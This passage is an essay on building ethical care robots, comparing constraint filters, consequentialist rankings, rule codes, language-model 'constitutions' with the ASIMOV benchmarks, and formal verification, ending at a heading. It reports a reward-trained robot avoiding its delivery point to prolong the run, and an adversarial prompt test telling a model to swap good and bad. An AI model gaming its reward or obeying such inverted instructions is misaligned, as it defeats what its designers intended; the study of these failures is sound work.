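subject to pᵢ(a) ≤ δ for every person i

Here A is the list of possible acts, EV(a) is the expected value of act a, pᵢ(a) is the probability that the robot injures person i by doing a, and δ is the highest probability the designer will accept. The robot discards every act that has more than a δ chance of injuring any one person, then does the remaining act with the highest expected value. With a penalty of weight k, it would instead maximise EV(a) − k × Σ pᵢ(a). Under the constraint, no benefit can outweigh a risk above δ, because the robot discards the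 act before it compares values.

| Case | Penalty of 3 | Strict priority | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring one person would spare three | Holds back (4 against 3) | Holds back | Holds back |
| Injuring one person would spare five | Injures one (4 against 5) | Holds back | Holds back |
| Every act is sure to injure somebody | Picks the lowest total cost | Picks the fewest injuries by the robot | Has no act left |
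| Every movement carries a slight risk | Moves if the benefit is worth it | Stands still | Moves if the risk is within δ |

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that when the filter removes every option, the robot should send the result back to the component that proposes acts, so that it can look for better ones. If that fails, stopping is the obvious default, but a robot already rolling toward two people may still hit one of them after it cuts its motors.

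A working robot needs a δ above 0, so this filter only caps risk, like the limit on Tom's chance of falling, whereas Nozick had an absolute limit in mind. A designer can get closer to an absolute limit by filtering plans instead of outcomes. The robot can't guarantee that it will never hurt anyone, but it can reject any plan that includes hitting a person, locking a door or stating something false. This works only for acts that somebody has listed. For example, a plan that lets Ruth go on believing a mistake would pass the check if it didn't include saying anything false.

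### Restating limits as outcomes

Some philosophers think a ranking of outcomes can include any such limit, just as it can include the Ten Commandments. James Dreier, quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), does this by counting whatever a theory forbids as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the forbidden act gets a "lexically prior negative weight", which means that avoiding it takes strict priority.

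The recipe goes wrong if it counts other people's violations the same as the robot's own. Suppose a designer tries to forbid deception by having the robot minimise the number of lies told in the care home. Two of Tom's relatives are each about to lie to him about the sale of his house. The robot can prevent both lies by lying to Ruth so that she keeps the relatives talking in the garden until visiting hours end. One lie is fewer than two, so the robot lies to Ruth. Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights". It reduces the total number of violations but doesn't protect Ruth from being lied to.

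Douglas Portmore and others respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander should prefer one broken promise to two. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs.

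A programmer can do the same for a robot by counting only the robot's own lies. But the robot might then tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow. And if a hundred robots run the same software, somebody has to decide whether a lie by one counts as a lie by all. If it does, each robot will lie to stop two others from lying. A filter that rejects every plan containing a lie avoids both problems.

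Brown argues that theories with a separate ranking for each agent are not consequentialist. Brown defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds and that everybody should bring about the best world they can. Suppose only Abe breaks a promise in one world, and only Bert does in another. If each man must keep his own promise, Abe should choose the world where Bert breaks his, and Bert should choose the world where Abe does. A single ranking can't put each world above the other.

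Absolute prohibitions don't fit the definition either if they sometimes forbid every available act, because a complete ranking of a finite list always has something at the top. Some theories that require only a good enough act also don't fit. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. When the available acts are worth 120, 100 and 80, the act worth 100 is right and the act worth 80 is wrong, so the act worth 100 must rank higher. If an act worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the theory makes the acts worth 100 and 80 both right, but the definition allows only the higher-ranked of the two to be right.

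Brown regards these limits as good news for consequentialists, since a theory that could absorb every rival would be empty. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* (2022) disagrees about where the limits lie. It defends a version of consequentialism that is the same for every agent but still includes constraints, because it assesses outcomes in first-person terms. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) objects to using a separate ranking of outcomes for each agent. It argues that such rankings allow cases where everyone acts wrongly, yet everyone has more reason to prefer the result to what would have happened if all had acted rightly.

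For an engineer, how a robot's program handles absolute prohibitions matters much more than whether the program is called "consequentialist". A filter that removes every prohibited act can leave the robot with no permitted act, whereas a ranking with strict priorities always picks one, so replacing the filter with a ranking changes what the robot does when every available act is prohibited. In easier cases, restating prohibitions as a ranking can be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar restates his duty-based theory as a ranking only to apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain, as they always are for a robot.

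### Reasons in place of rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers often try to teach moral behaviour through rewards, such as −1 for pushing somebody into a river and +1 for a rescue. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that these numbers also determine how many rescues justify a push, even if nobody has considered that question. Using rewards this way also presupposes that morality consists of weighing outcomes.

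Dargasz built a simulated delivery robot that works from reasons instead. It has to take a package across a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the river if it collides with them. People also fall in by accident and drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot starts with no moral rules. When it neglects a duty, a "moral judge" identifies the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The judge was a program in the tests but could be a group of people. The robot then adds a rule, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time. Rules that set limits block movements that would break them, while rules that set a goal hand control to a network trained for that goal.

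The rules conflict when one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The judge had taught the robot to put rescue first, so it set aside the ban on pushing. Dargasz ran 1,000 such cases, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person on the bridge into the water and a 10% chance at each step that the person in the water would drown. The robot arrived in time in 761 runs and pushed somebody off the bridge in 456. When the chance of drowning rose to 30% a step, it rescued 413 people and pushed in 450. The robot still put rescue first, because the rules take no account of probabilities.

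For comparison, Dargasz trained another robot on rewards, in a version of the bridge world where drowning and pushing didn't depend on chance. In 1,000 runs it made 874 rescues, delivered the package every time and pushed nobody. It had learned to wait a moment for the bridge to clear, which still left time to reach the drowning person. In the same world, the reason-based robot occasionally pushed people and made far fewer rescues.

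Part of that gap arose because the reward-trained robot had learned where somebody was going to fall in and waited there, which wouldn't work in an unfamiliar place. In another test it walked around its delivery point instead of stepping onto it, probably because a delivery would have ended the run before it could make a rescue.

One advantage of the reason-based design is that an overseer can read the ranking, see why the robot pushed somebody, and reverse the order. But this robot chose worse than the reward-trained one. Dargasz argues that putting rescue first was sound, because the judge didn't know how likely a push or a drowning was. That defence is hard to accept once the figures are known. Nozick would reject the pushes outright, and a utilitarian would want to know how many of the 450 people drowned. Dargasz leaves using expected outcomes to set priorities to future work.

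### The patient who refuses medicine

Nozick's constraints protect Ruth from being used for someone else's benefit, but less clearly from a robot that interferes for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this worried Nozick, who opposed paternalism but saw that a ban on sacrificing one person for another doesn't rule it out. Care robots will face this problem far more often than they face a choice about sacrificing one person to save others.

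In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael and Susan Anderson describe a Nao robot that they programmed with their rule for medicine reminders. When a competent adult refuses a pill, the robot balances three duties: to secure the medicine's benefit, to prevent the harm of a missed dose, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A learning program derived this balance from cases that people had already judged. Under the resulting principle, the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

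An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot then recalculates as time passes.

A simplified version that tracks only harm, with invented numbers, might repeat its reminder when the harm reaches 1 and report the refusal when it reaches 3. Suppose a patient refuses a heart pill at 10 a.m., and the harm from missing it rises steadily from 0 to 4 over eight hours. The robot accepts the refusal at first, reminds the patient again at noon, and emails the doctor at 4 p.m. if the patient still hasn't taken the pill. If the medicine is a vitamin tablet, and missing it causes a harm of at most 0.5, the robot accepts the refusal and does nothing more.

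These thresholds capture part of what respect for autonomy requires. The robot leaves small matters to the patient, waits before nagging, and waits longer before telling anyone. It also never forces a patient to take a pill, but that is because force isn't on its list of acts, not because of the thresholds. Leaving force off the list is in effect a filter, though nobody had to write one. If a designer added force to the list and gave it a threshold too, the robot would use force when a refusal was dangerous enough.

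The thresholds take no account of why the patient refused. The robot treats someone who has decided they would rather have a clear head than a longer life the same as someone who has mistaken the pill for a different one. Competent adults can generally refuse medical treatment even when refusing is dangerous, which is when the right matters most to them, but in the robot's calculation a large enough danger outweighs autonomy. Reporting the refusal to the doctor is easier to defend than giving more reminders, because the doctor can ask the patient for the reason. One improvement would be to treat autonomy as a constraint rather than just something to weigh, so that once the patient confirmed the refusal to a nurse, the robot would stop reminding them, however great the harm.

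### Harm the robot causes and harm it allows

A limit on the injuries a robot inflicts depends on a distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, defend this distinction for robots in healthcare. They start from the medical principle "do no harm", which puts avoiding direct harm ahead of preventing harm from other causes, and so forbids killing one person to save five. They point out that Asimov's First Law blurs the distinction between causing and allowing harm.

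Hutler and colleagues also argue that professionals shouldn't hand a task to a robot unless they reasonably believe it will respect their own duties. Otherwise people could escape a duty by delegating the forbidden act. They accept that this may not apply when a robot can't do significant harm, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps somebody's toe. The argument seems right for care robots. If a nurse may not lock Ruth in, it would be odd if the nurse could have a robot do it.

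It isn't always clear whether a robot causes a harm or allows it. One test is to compare what happens with what would have happened if the robot had never been there. Suppose Tom gets out of his chair because the robot is holding his arm, and he falls when it lets go to help somebody else. Without the robot he would have stayed in the chair, so the robot has harmed him. But suppose he was already falling when the robot caught him. By the same test, letting go only allows the fall, although most people would think the robot shouldn't drop him once it has caught him. A robot can also cause harm by doing nothing, for instance by standing still in a doorway during a fire.

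A strict reading of "do no harm" would rule out much ordinary care. Hutler and colleagues think it would count against a risky operation that might save a patient's limb. Many patients would want that operation, so the principle seems to need an exception for risks that people accept for their own benefit, as Tom did with the grab.

A duty to prevent harm has the opposite problem, since it can spread without limit. A robot that had to prevent all the harm it could might take away its residents' cigarettes, and it would abandon them for needier strangers, as a strictly utilitarian robot would abandon its owner. VIKI applied the First Law to humanity as a whole and confined people. Hutler and colleagues say that designers must give a robot a sphere of responsibility. They compare robots with search-and-rescue dogs, which nobody expects to judge whose life should come first.

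The robot's duty to help could reasonably cover the residents in its care and anyone it has already started to help. For everyone else, the robot could raise the alarm, which takes little effort. The ban on causing harm should still protect visitors and passers-by.

### When keeping the limit leads to disaster

Rigid limits can stop a robot from preventing a disaster. Suppose gas is leaking in the care home's kitchen, and a confused man is standing in front of the shut-off valve and won't move. The robot's filter forbids it to push anyone, so forty people might die even though pushing him aside would risk only a bruise. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when breaking them would prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

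A designer could let the robot break the limit when doing so would prevent more than, say, twenty deaths. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. A more serious worry is that the robot may be wrong about the emergency. Suppose a real emergency that threatens forty lives occurs once in 100,000 days of operation, and the sensors wrongly report one every 1,000 days. The robot would then act on 100 false alarms for each real emergency. If it only pushes people aside, saving forty lives justifies about a hundred bruises. But if the exception allowed it to kill one person each time, it would kill 101 people to save 40. A utilitarian can therefore support an absolute ban on killing by robots because of its results, without believing in rights.

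Nozick's view of smaller violations also suggests treating a push differently from a killing. He allows some boundary crossings without consent if the person responsible pays full compensation, which is possible for a bruise but not for a death. A designer could likewise let the robot weigh harms that can be compensated and filter out actions that cause other harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that compensation may make up for the loss but not for the wrong of using someone. This objection is weak in the case of the man at the valve, because the robot only needs him out of the way. It would be stronger in Ruth's case if the home paid her for every night it locked her in to save the staff time.

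The Andersons argue more cautiously in Scientific American that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. Under that rule, the robot would call a member of staff and wait. With gas leaking there may be no time for that, so somebody still has to decide beforehand what the robot does if no one answers. The care home could also install a second valve outside the kitchen.

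## Fixing the rules in advance and checking them

Somebody has to decide before the gas leaks whether the robot may push the man aside, and could settle many other questions then too. Many consequentialists recommend that designers weigh the outcomes in advance, with time and evidence that a robot in a corridor doesn't have, and then give the robot rules.

### Rules chosen for their results

Rule consequentialism builds this into the moral theory. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the ideal code of rules forbids it. The ideal code is the one with the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. Internalising a code includes feeling guilty about breaking it. Value is mostly welfare, with some extra weight for the worst off. The effort of teaching a code counts against it, so a simpler code that people can learn is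 better than one with thousands of exceptions. Hooker expects the ideal code to contain familiar rules against injuring people and breaking promises, plus a rule requiring people to prevent disasters even if this means breaking another rule. A robot with that code would presumably push the man away from the valve.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare keeps a utilitarian criterion of rightness for acts but makes rules part of the decision procedure. Most of the time, people think at the intuitive level, where they follow general principles they have absorbed. They need the critical level, where they work out the consequences in full, to choose those principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare places real people somewhere between an imagined "archangel", who knows everything and can always think critically, and a "prole", who never can.

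A robot and its designers can divide these levels between them. The designers think critically, using accident records and slow simulations, and the robot works at the intuitive level. The code would then be the same for Hooker and Hare, who would disagree only about how to describe the results. If the robot follows a good rule and somebody gets hurt, Hooker can say that it did the right thing, while Hare would say that it did the wrong thing, although its designers were right to give it the rule.

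J. J. C. Smart called this sort of loyalty to rules "rule worship". Suppose a rule forbids the robot to enter bedrooms at night unless somebody calls, and it hears Tom fall. If the rule exists only to make things go better, why keep it when breaking it would clearly be better? The usual reply is that the agent seldom knows this. The thud might be Tom or a dropped book, and a robot that trusted its own guess might wake people every night. This reply works only when the robot's guesses are poor. Hooker replies instead that rule consequentialism is supported by how well it fits people's considered moral convictions compared with its rivals, and doesn't rest on a commitment to maximise the good. This may clear the theory of inconsistency, but it won't help a designer who adopted rules purely for their results.

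David Lyons raised the opposite worry in 1965, that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Whenever breaking a rule would give a better result than following it, a consequentialist has a reason to add an exception. After enough exceptions, the rules recommend exactly what case-by-case judgment would. Hooker answers that people couldn't learn a code with so many exceptions and couldn't rely on one another to keep it.

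Half of this answer is weaker for robots, because a rule with 10,000 exceptions is easy to copy to another robot, and the copy won't feel tempted to cheat. But Ruth still needs to know what the robot will do when she tells it to leave, and the robot needs a sensor that can recognise each exception. The best code for a robot is therefore probably longer than the best code for a person, but still far from judging every case afresh.

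### One program in many robots

A nurse who makes an exception for Ruth treats one resident differently, but an exception written into a program applies to every robot that runs it, whenever its sensors detect the same situation. The designer is therefore choosing a policy, a fixed mapping from situations to acts. If 5,000 robots are in use and each makes the same mistake once a year, that mistake happens about 14 times a day.

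Shared software also makes mistakes harder to catch. Nurses make different mistakes, so one may notice what another has missed, but a second robot running the same program will repeat the first one's error. However, a correction can reach every robot overnight.

A policy also changes what people expect. Suppose the designers let robots lie whenever a lie would do more good than harm. Residents would find out, and then they might not believe a robot that truthfully warned them of a wet floor. The designers can't ignore this loss of trust, even if each lie has a negligible effect on its own, because the policy will lead to thousands of lies.

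This makes the dispute between act and rule consequentialists much less important for designers. Releasing software is an act, and its consequences are those of the whole policy. An act consequentialist evaluating that act therefore has to compare policies, much as a rule consequentialist would.

### When a rule does better than judgment

Whether a simple rule or a case-by-case calculation is the best policy depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. Suppose a care-home robot picks things up off the floor so that nobody trips, and finds 1,000 objects over a month. Handling an object correctly scores 1. A mistake, such as putting away a walking stick that somebody needs, scores −12. Leaving an object alone scores 0. Under a cautious rule, the robot handles only the 300 clearest cases, such as dropped cutlery, and leaves everything else alone.

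| Policy | Right | Wrong | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all 1,000 cases, 10% errors | 900 | 100 | 900 − 1,200 = −300 |
| Follow the rule in 300 clear cases, 1% errors | 297 | 3 | 297 − 36 = +261 |
| Judge all 1,000 cases, 5% errors | 950 | 50 | 950 − 600 = +350 |

The robot that judges everything does worse than one that never picks anything up if it errs 10% of the time, but better if it errs 5% of the time. The two policies do equally well at an error rate of about 5.7%.

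The overall error rate can be lower than the error rate in unclear cases. If the judging robot also errs in only 1% of the clear cases, then at an overall rate of 10% it makes 97 of its 100 mistakes among the other 700 objects, an error rate of about 14%. Acting on unclear cases is worthwhile only if the robot gets fewer than about 7.7% of them wrong. A designer could therefore measure the error rate for each kind of object and extend the rule to a new kind once the robot judges it accurately enough.

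So the consequentialist case for rules depends on measurements, and a better robot may need fewer rules. Someone who thinks a robot should never read Ruth's letters, however good its judgment, wants a constraint for a different kind of reason.

### Ethics for a single job

Error rates are easier to measure when a robot has only one job. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) reviews several single-purpose systems, including MedEthEx, a program by the Andersons and Armen for advising health workers whose patients refuse treatment. Like their later medicine-reminder robot, it learned its principle from cases that people had already decided, but it recommended challenging a refusal only when the patient's decision wasn't fully autonomous. This condition partly takes into account why the patient refused. A health worker can judge whether fear or confusion led to the refusal,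 but a robot at the bedside would have to detect this for itself.

Rules can be unclear even when a robot's job is narrow. Arkin's ethical governor checks attacks against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and looks up how much harm to bystanders is acceptable given the military importance of the target. Sharkey cites an objection by Andreas Matthias, who points to a rule of engagement from Kosovo that let soldiers fire on somebody who was unlawfully about to endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, the robot has to work out what a stranger intends. Matthias adds that the governor is really an adviser, because commanders can override it when they consider the military need great enough.

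Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, also favour values specific to one domain, which they think may be more practical than principles for a universal moral theory. The rules could come from ethicists, lawyers and the people who use the machine. This seems right as engineering, but it leaves the robot without guidance when something happens outside its job, such as when a robot that delivers trays finds somebody on the floor.

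### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists told an interviewer that they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested what they call robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-English rules that go in front of each request to the model. The team, at Google DeepMind, had models write most of the rules:

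1. Take a picture from a robot's camera, and have one model suggest a hazard and another draw it in, such as a small child beside the robot.
2. Have a model write good and bad instructions for the new scene, with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. Merge the rules, adding a new one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
4. Have a model invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule, and repeat.
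5. Let people review and edit the list.

Step 4 is a small example of Lyons's worry. Asimov's First Law stops a robot surgeon from operating because it forbids injuring a human being, so the model softened the law to let the robot minimise harm instead. The new rule lets the surgeon operate, but it could also let a robot knock over a bystander to stop a runaway trolley. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules tended to become general and wordy.

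To test the constitutions, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on robot videos, hospital injury reports and science fiction. The model has to say whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. In a second, adversarial test, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
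|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, overstates how much constitutions help in ordinary use, where that constitution added only about four points. The gain under attack is much larger, but the comparison favours the constitutions because the model without one had to say whether an instruction was undesirable just after the prompt had reversed the meaning of "undesirable". Amending the rules improved results for some constitutions but worsened them for Asimov's laws.

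The winning constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is too long for people to analyse and slows the model down. The burden of reading it is similar to the burden of teaching a code that Hooker describes. The 32-rule version is one twenty-fourth as long and scores two points lower.

Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people in about one normal case in eight. Given the stakes in the example of the objects on the floor, a robot that made mistakes that often would do more harm than good. The benchmark contains deliberately awkward cases and the model is now old, so the figure doesn't predict how well a current robot would do in a care home.

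Some of the mistakes came from the model reading the rules too literally. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because a rule required care with fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a robot needs common sense to apply one. They also don't want a single constitution for all robots, because laws and cultures differ.

### Newer tests

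The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, was a harder test. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how a proposed act would change the risk, the ability a consequentialist robot depends on most, with a top score of 74%. Two of the three recognised risks much less accurately in videos than in text.

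The models had the most trouble with rules about the robot's own body. A typical rule prohibited the robot from lifting anything over 20 kg, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included an object that broke the rule. More time to reason helped every model, and extra training on worked examples produced a model that outperformed all the others. Written rules in general have this weakness, since a robot can understand a rule and still misjudge the facts needed to apply it, such as the weight of a box.

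*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. It tests the model that plans a robot's work and assigns tasks to the model that moves its limbs. The planner should refuse unsafe requests, detect impossible tasks, and request human help when uncertain. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the new planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it only when the area was clear.

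These tests still don't cover everything a care home would want to know. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks how a model behaves under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgments don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences of events.

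### A model trained on consequentialism

A constitution can also shape a model during training, so that the model no longer has to read it each time. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with four constitutions in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. Three came from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth told the model to serve humans and let them choose the goals. The researchers started with a small chat model that would help with almost anything. A much larger model used one constitution to criticise and rewrite the small model's answers to harmful requests. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

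Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 test requests. Afterwards it gave far fewer, even when all the rewritten answers concerned harassment:

| Constitution | Harmful answers after broad training | After training on harassment only |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| Duty-based | 6.3% | 22.8% |
| Virtue-based | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| Service to humans | 15.8% | 35.8% |

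Broad training also shifted the consequentialist model's answers about moral theory towards utilitarianism. It gave the utilitarian answer on 82% of the statements about utilitarianism, up from 61%, and the duty-based answer on 13% of the statements about duty, down from 63%. Its training had included requests such as how to ruin a colleague's reputation, but no questions like these about moral theory.

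The harm rates are weak evidence about which theory a robot should follow, because nearly any moral theory requires refusing these requests. The models gave different reasons for the same refusal. A robot needs guidance in cases where the theories disagree, and the consequentialist constitution is vague about those cases. It allows welfare to be assessed by the total, by the average or with extra weight for the worse off, and it allows either actual or expected consequences to count, so a designer would still have to choose.

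The constitution also allows agents to use rules of thumb and describes rule consequentialism. The questionnaire barely accounted for either. It counted an answer as utilitarian if it disagreed with always following precise moral rules, even when this sometimes causes more harm, though a rule consequentialist might well agree with following them. These results also cover only what a chat model wrote, so nobody yet knows whether a robot trained in the same way would act on the theory it endorses.

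### Proving that an engine keeps its priorities

Unlike a benchmark, which tests only a sample of cases, a proof can cover all of them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the Bristol consequence engine so that they could analyse it with a model checker. A model checker explores every possible run of a program to find any that breaks a stated requirement.

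The engine's revised rule puts humans first and the robot second. The engine keeps only the acts that do the least harm to humans and, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. The robot then picks whichever remaining act takes it closest to its goal. This fixes the original rule, which didn't use the robot's safety to break ties.

The checker needs a finite world, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two people at one side. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole, and the robot can travel in a straight line to any square. For each person, they proved that if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that person never falls into the hole.

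Dennis, Fisher and Winfield couldn't prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the second person falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The first person is always safe. The robot can't tell that people are in danger until they move. By then it has gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and the hole lies between it and the second person. The ethical component works as intended throughout, and the second person falls because the robot prefers squares near its goal. They note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among suitable squares.

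They also checked the engine on its own, with four abstract acts. Each act could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a fall or a collision, for the human or for the robot. That makes 16 combinations for each act and 65,536 for all four together. In every one, the engine selected an act predicted to leave the human in the hole only when all the other acts were predicted to do the same.

### What a proof leaves open

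The proof about rescues depends on what the robot believes. If its camera mistakes Tom for a coat stand, the robot won't believe that he is in danger, and it can let him fall while still meeting the proved requirement. The proof also covers only the grid, where the robot always saved at least one person. The physical robot often saved neither. The grid was much cruder than the physical setup, and the physical robot used a different program that scored acts by weighted sums.

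A proof doesn't show that the requirement was the right one either. Somebody could prove that the Munich car planner always chooses the path with the lowest cost, and the proof would hold even if the cost formula rewarded the car for endangering reckless people. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge similar limits. Their language can't express that a disaster for the robot matters more than a slight harm to a human, doesn't account for context, and handles one act at a time. It also relies on priorities that somebody else has already set.

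Dyoub and Lisi check for a different kind of fault. They write ethical rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. A missed dose might count as "high risk" to degree 0.7, for example, and a rule might say that if the risk is high, the machine should alert a nurse. They then turn the rules into a Petri net, a diagram whose circles stand for statements and whose bars stand for the rules that connect them. By tracing which circles can be reached from which, a program can find four kinds of error:

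- **Missing rules.** One rule applies only if the patient is confused, but nothing in the system ever establishes that a patient is confused.
- **Contradictions.** The same facts lead one chain of rules to alert the nurse and another not to.
- **Circles.** The risk is high because the patient needs a nurse, and the patient needs a nurse because the risk is high.
- **Redundancy.** Two rules do the same work.

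These checks are useful because people who write hundreds of rules will make all four mistakes. But they don't test whether the rules are good, so a set that required the robot to lock Ruth in every night could pass them all.

Proofs of this sort suit small programs with explicit rules, but no checker can go through every picture and sentence a language model might receive. A designer could still let the language model propose acts and have a small, separately verified component reject the forbidden ones. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a related arrangement, in which an independent "safety brain" checks each command before it reaches the robot's body. Their safety brain would read a constitution, however, and they haven't built the full system.

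### Keeping moral choices away from robots

Sharkey would rather keep robots out of situations that call for moral judgment, such as killing in war, supervising children and caring for old people. A robot carer has to decide which activities to help with and which to prevent, and Sharkey argues that it can't do this well without understanding people's needs and social situations. She also doubts that a machine without a living body could come to care about anyone, citing Patricia Churchland's view that human morality grew out of the biology of attachment.

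Sharkey is also concerned about responsibility. Deborah Johnson compares computer systems to landmines, which may go off long after the people who laid them have left. Those people remain responsible, and would still be responsible if the mines assessed their surroundings before exploding. Sharkey thinks people will find it easier to blame a robot if they call it "ethical". She would describe the Bristol experiments as work on safety, because keeping somebody out of a hole doesn't require interpreting a social situation.

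Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine researchers' reasons for building robots that reason morally, including preventing harm, earning public trust, and reasoning better than people do. They find none of these reasons convincing. Preventing harm, for instance, requires safe machines, but a machine can be safe without moral reasoning. They argue that commercial development of these robots should stop until someone offers better reasons.

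Defenders of machine ethics, such as Wendell Wallach and James Moor, answer that machines are becoming more autonomous anyway and need some sensitivity to moral considerations. Wallach adds that testing will reveal what the machines lack. Sharkey replies that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny to find out that it is a bad idea. That is a fair reply about nannies, but a robot's limits are often less obvious. Trials revealed, for instance, that the Bristol robot dithered between two people in danger.

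A stronger answer is that designing a robot involves moral choices even if the robot does no moral reasoning. A robot that carries trays will sometimes have to either brake hard and spill hot soup or bump into somebody. Its program will determine which it does, whether or not the designers thought about it, so they might as well choose deliberately. Sharkey could accept this because it keeps the responsibility with people. Giving robots rules that people have chosen and checked is much closer to her view than it seems.

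Her proposal to keep robots out of some jobs altogether is harder to answer, because a robot that isn't there makes no choices. A consequentialist would ask what would happen without the robot. Keeping it away may well be better for Tom if a nurse would take its place, but if nobody would, he will have no one to catch him when he falls.

Sharkey wrote in 2017 that existing systems worked only in narrow domains. This is no longer true of robots that run on language models, which can assess scenes that no programmer foresaw. But Google DeepMind forbids users of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the predecessor of its current planning model, from using its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. Under such a restriction, a robot might be allowed to carry Ruth's lunch to her room, but it would not be allowed to decide whether she may go into the garden alone.

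## How people judge robots that weigh outcomes

A consequentialist designer has to care what people think of a robot's decisions, because those opinions affect how much good the robot does. Suppose one care robot grabs anyone likely enough to fall, and would prevent 10 falls a year if every resident used it. A second robot grabs only people who have agreed beforehand, and would prevent 7. If half the residents refuse to have the first robot near them and a tenth refuse the second, the first will prevent about 5 falls a year and the second about 6.3.

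People can also change how they behave around a robot they keep. A resident who knows that it reports missed doses may hide her pills. Another who wants company may falsely call out that he is falling. A utilitarian has to count this avoidance and misuse among the effects of the robot's rules.

### Four miners and a repair robot

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first comparison of how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a runaway train about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Depending on the version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Across the two experiments, participants judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether the decision was morally wrong, and how much blame it deserved.

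People expected the robot more strongly than the man to make the sacrifice by switching the train, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. According to the review of earlier work in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought the sacrifice was wrong when the robot made it. People blamed the man much more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but they blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for switching it.

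Part of the evidence that people want robots to be utilitarian was weak from the start. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the original answers about permissibility from 127 participants. They found that 73.5% considered the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% considered it permissible for the man, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

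### Which findings held

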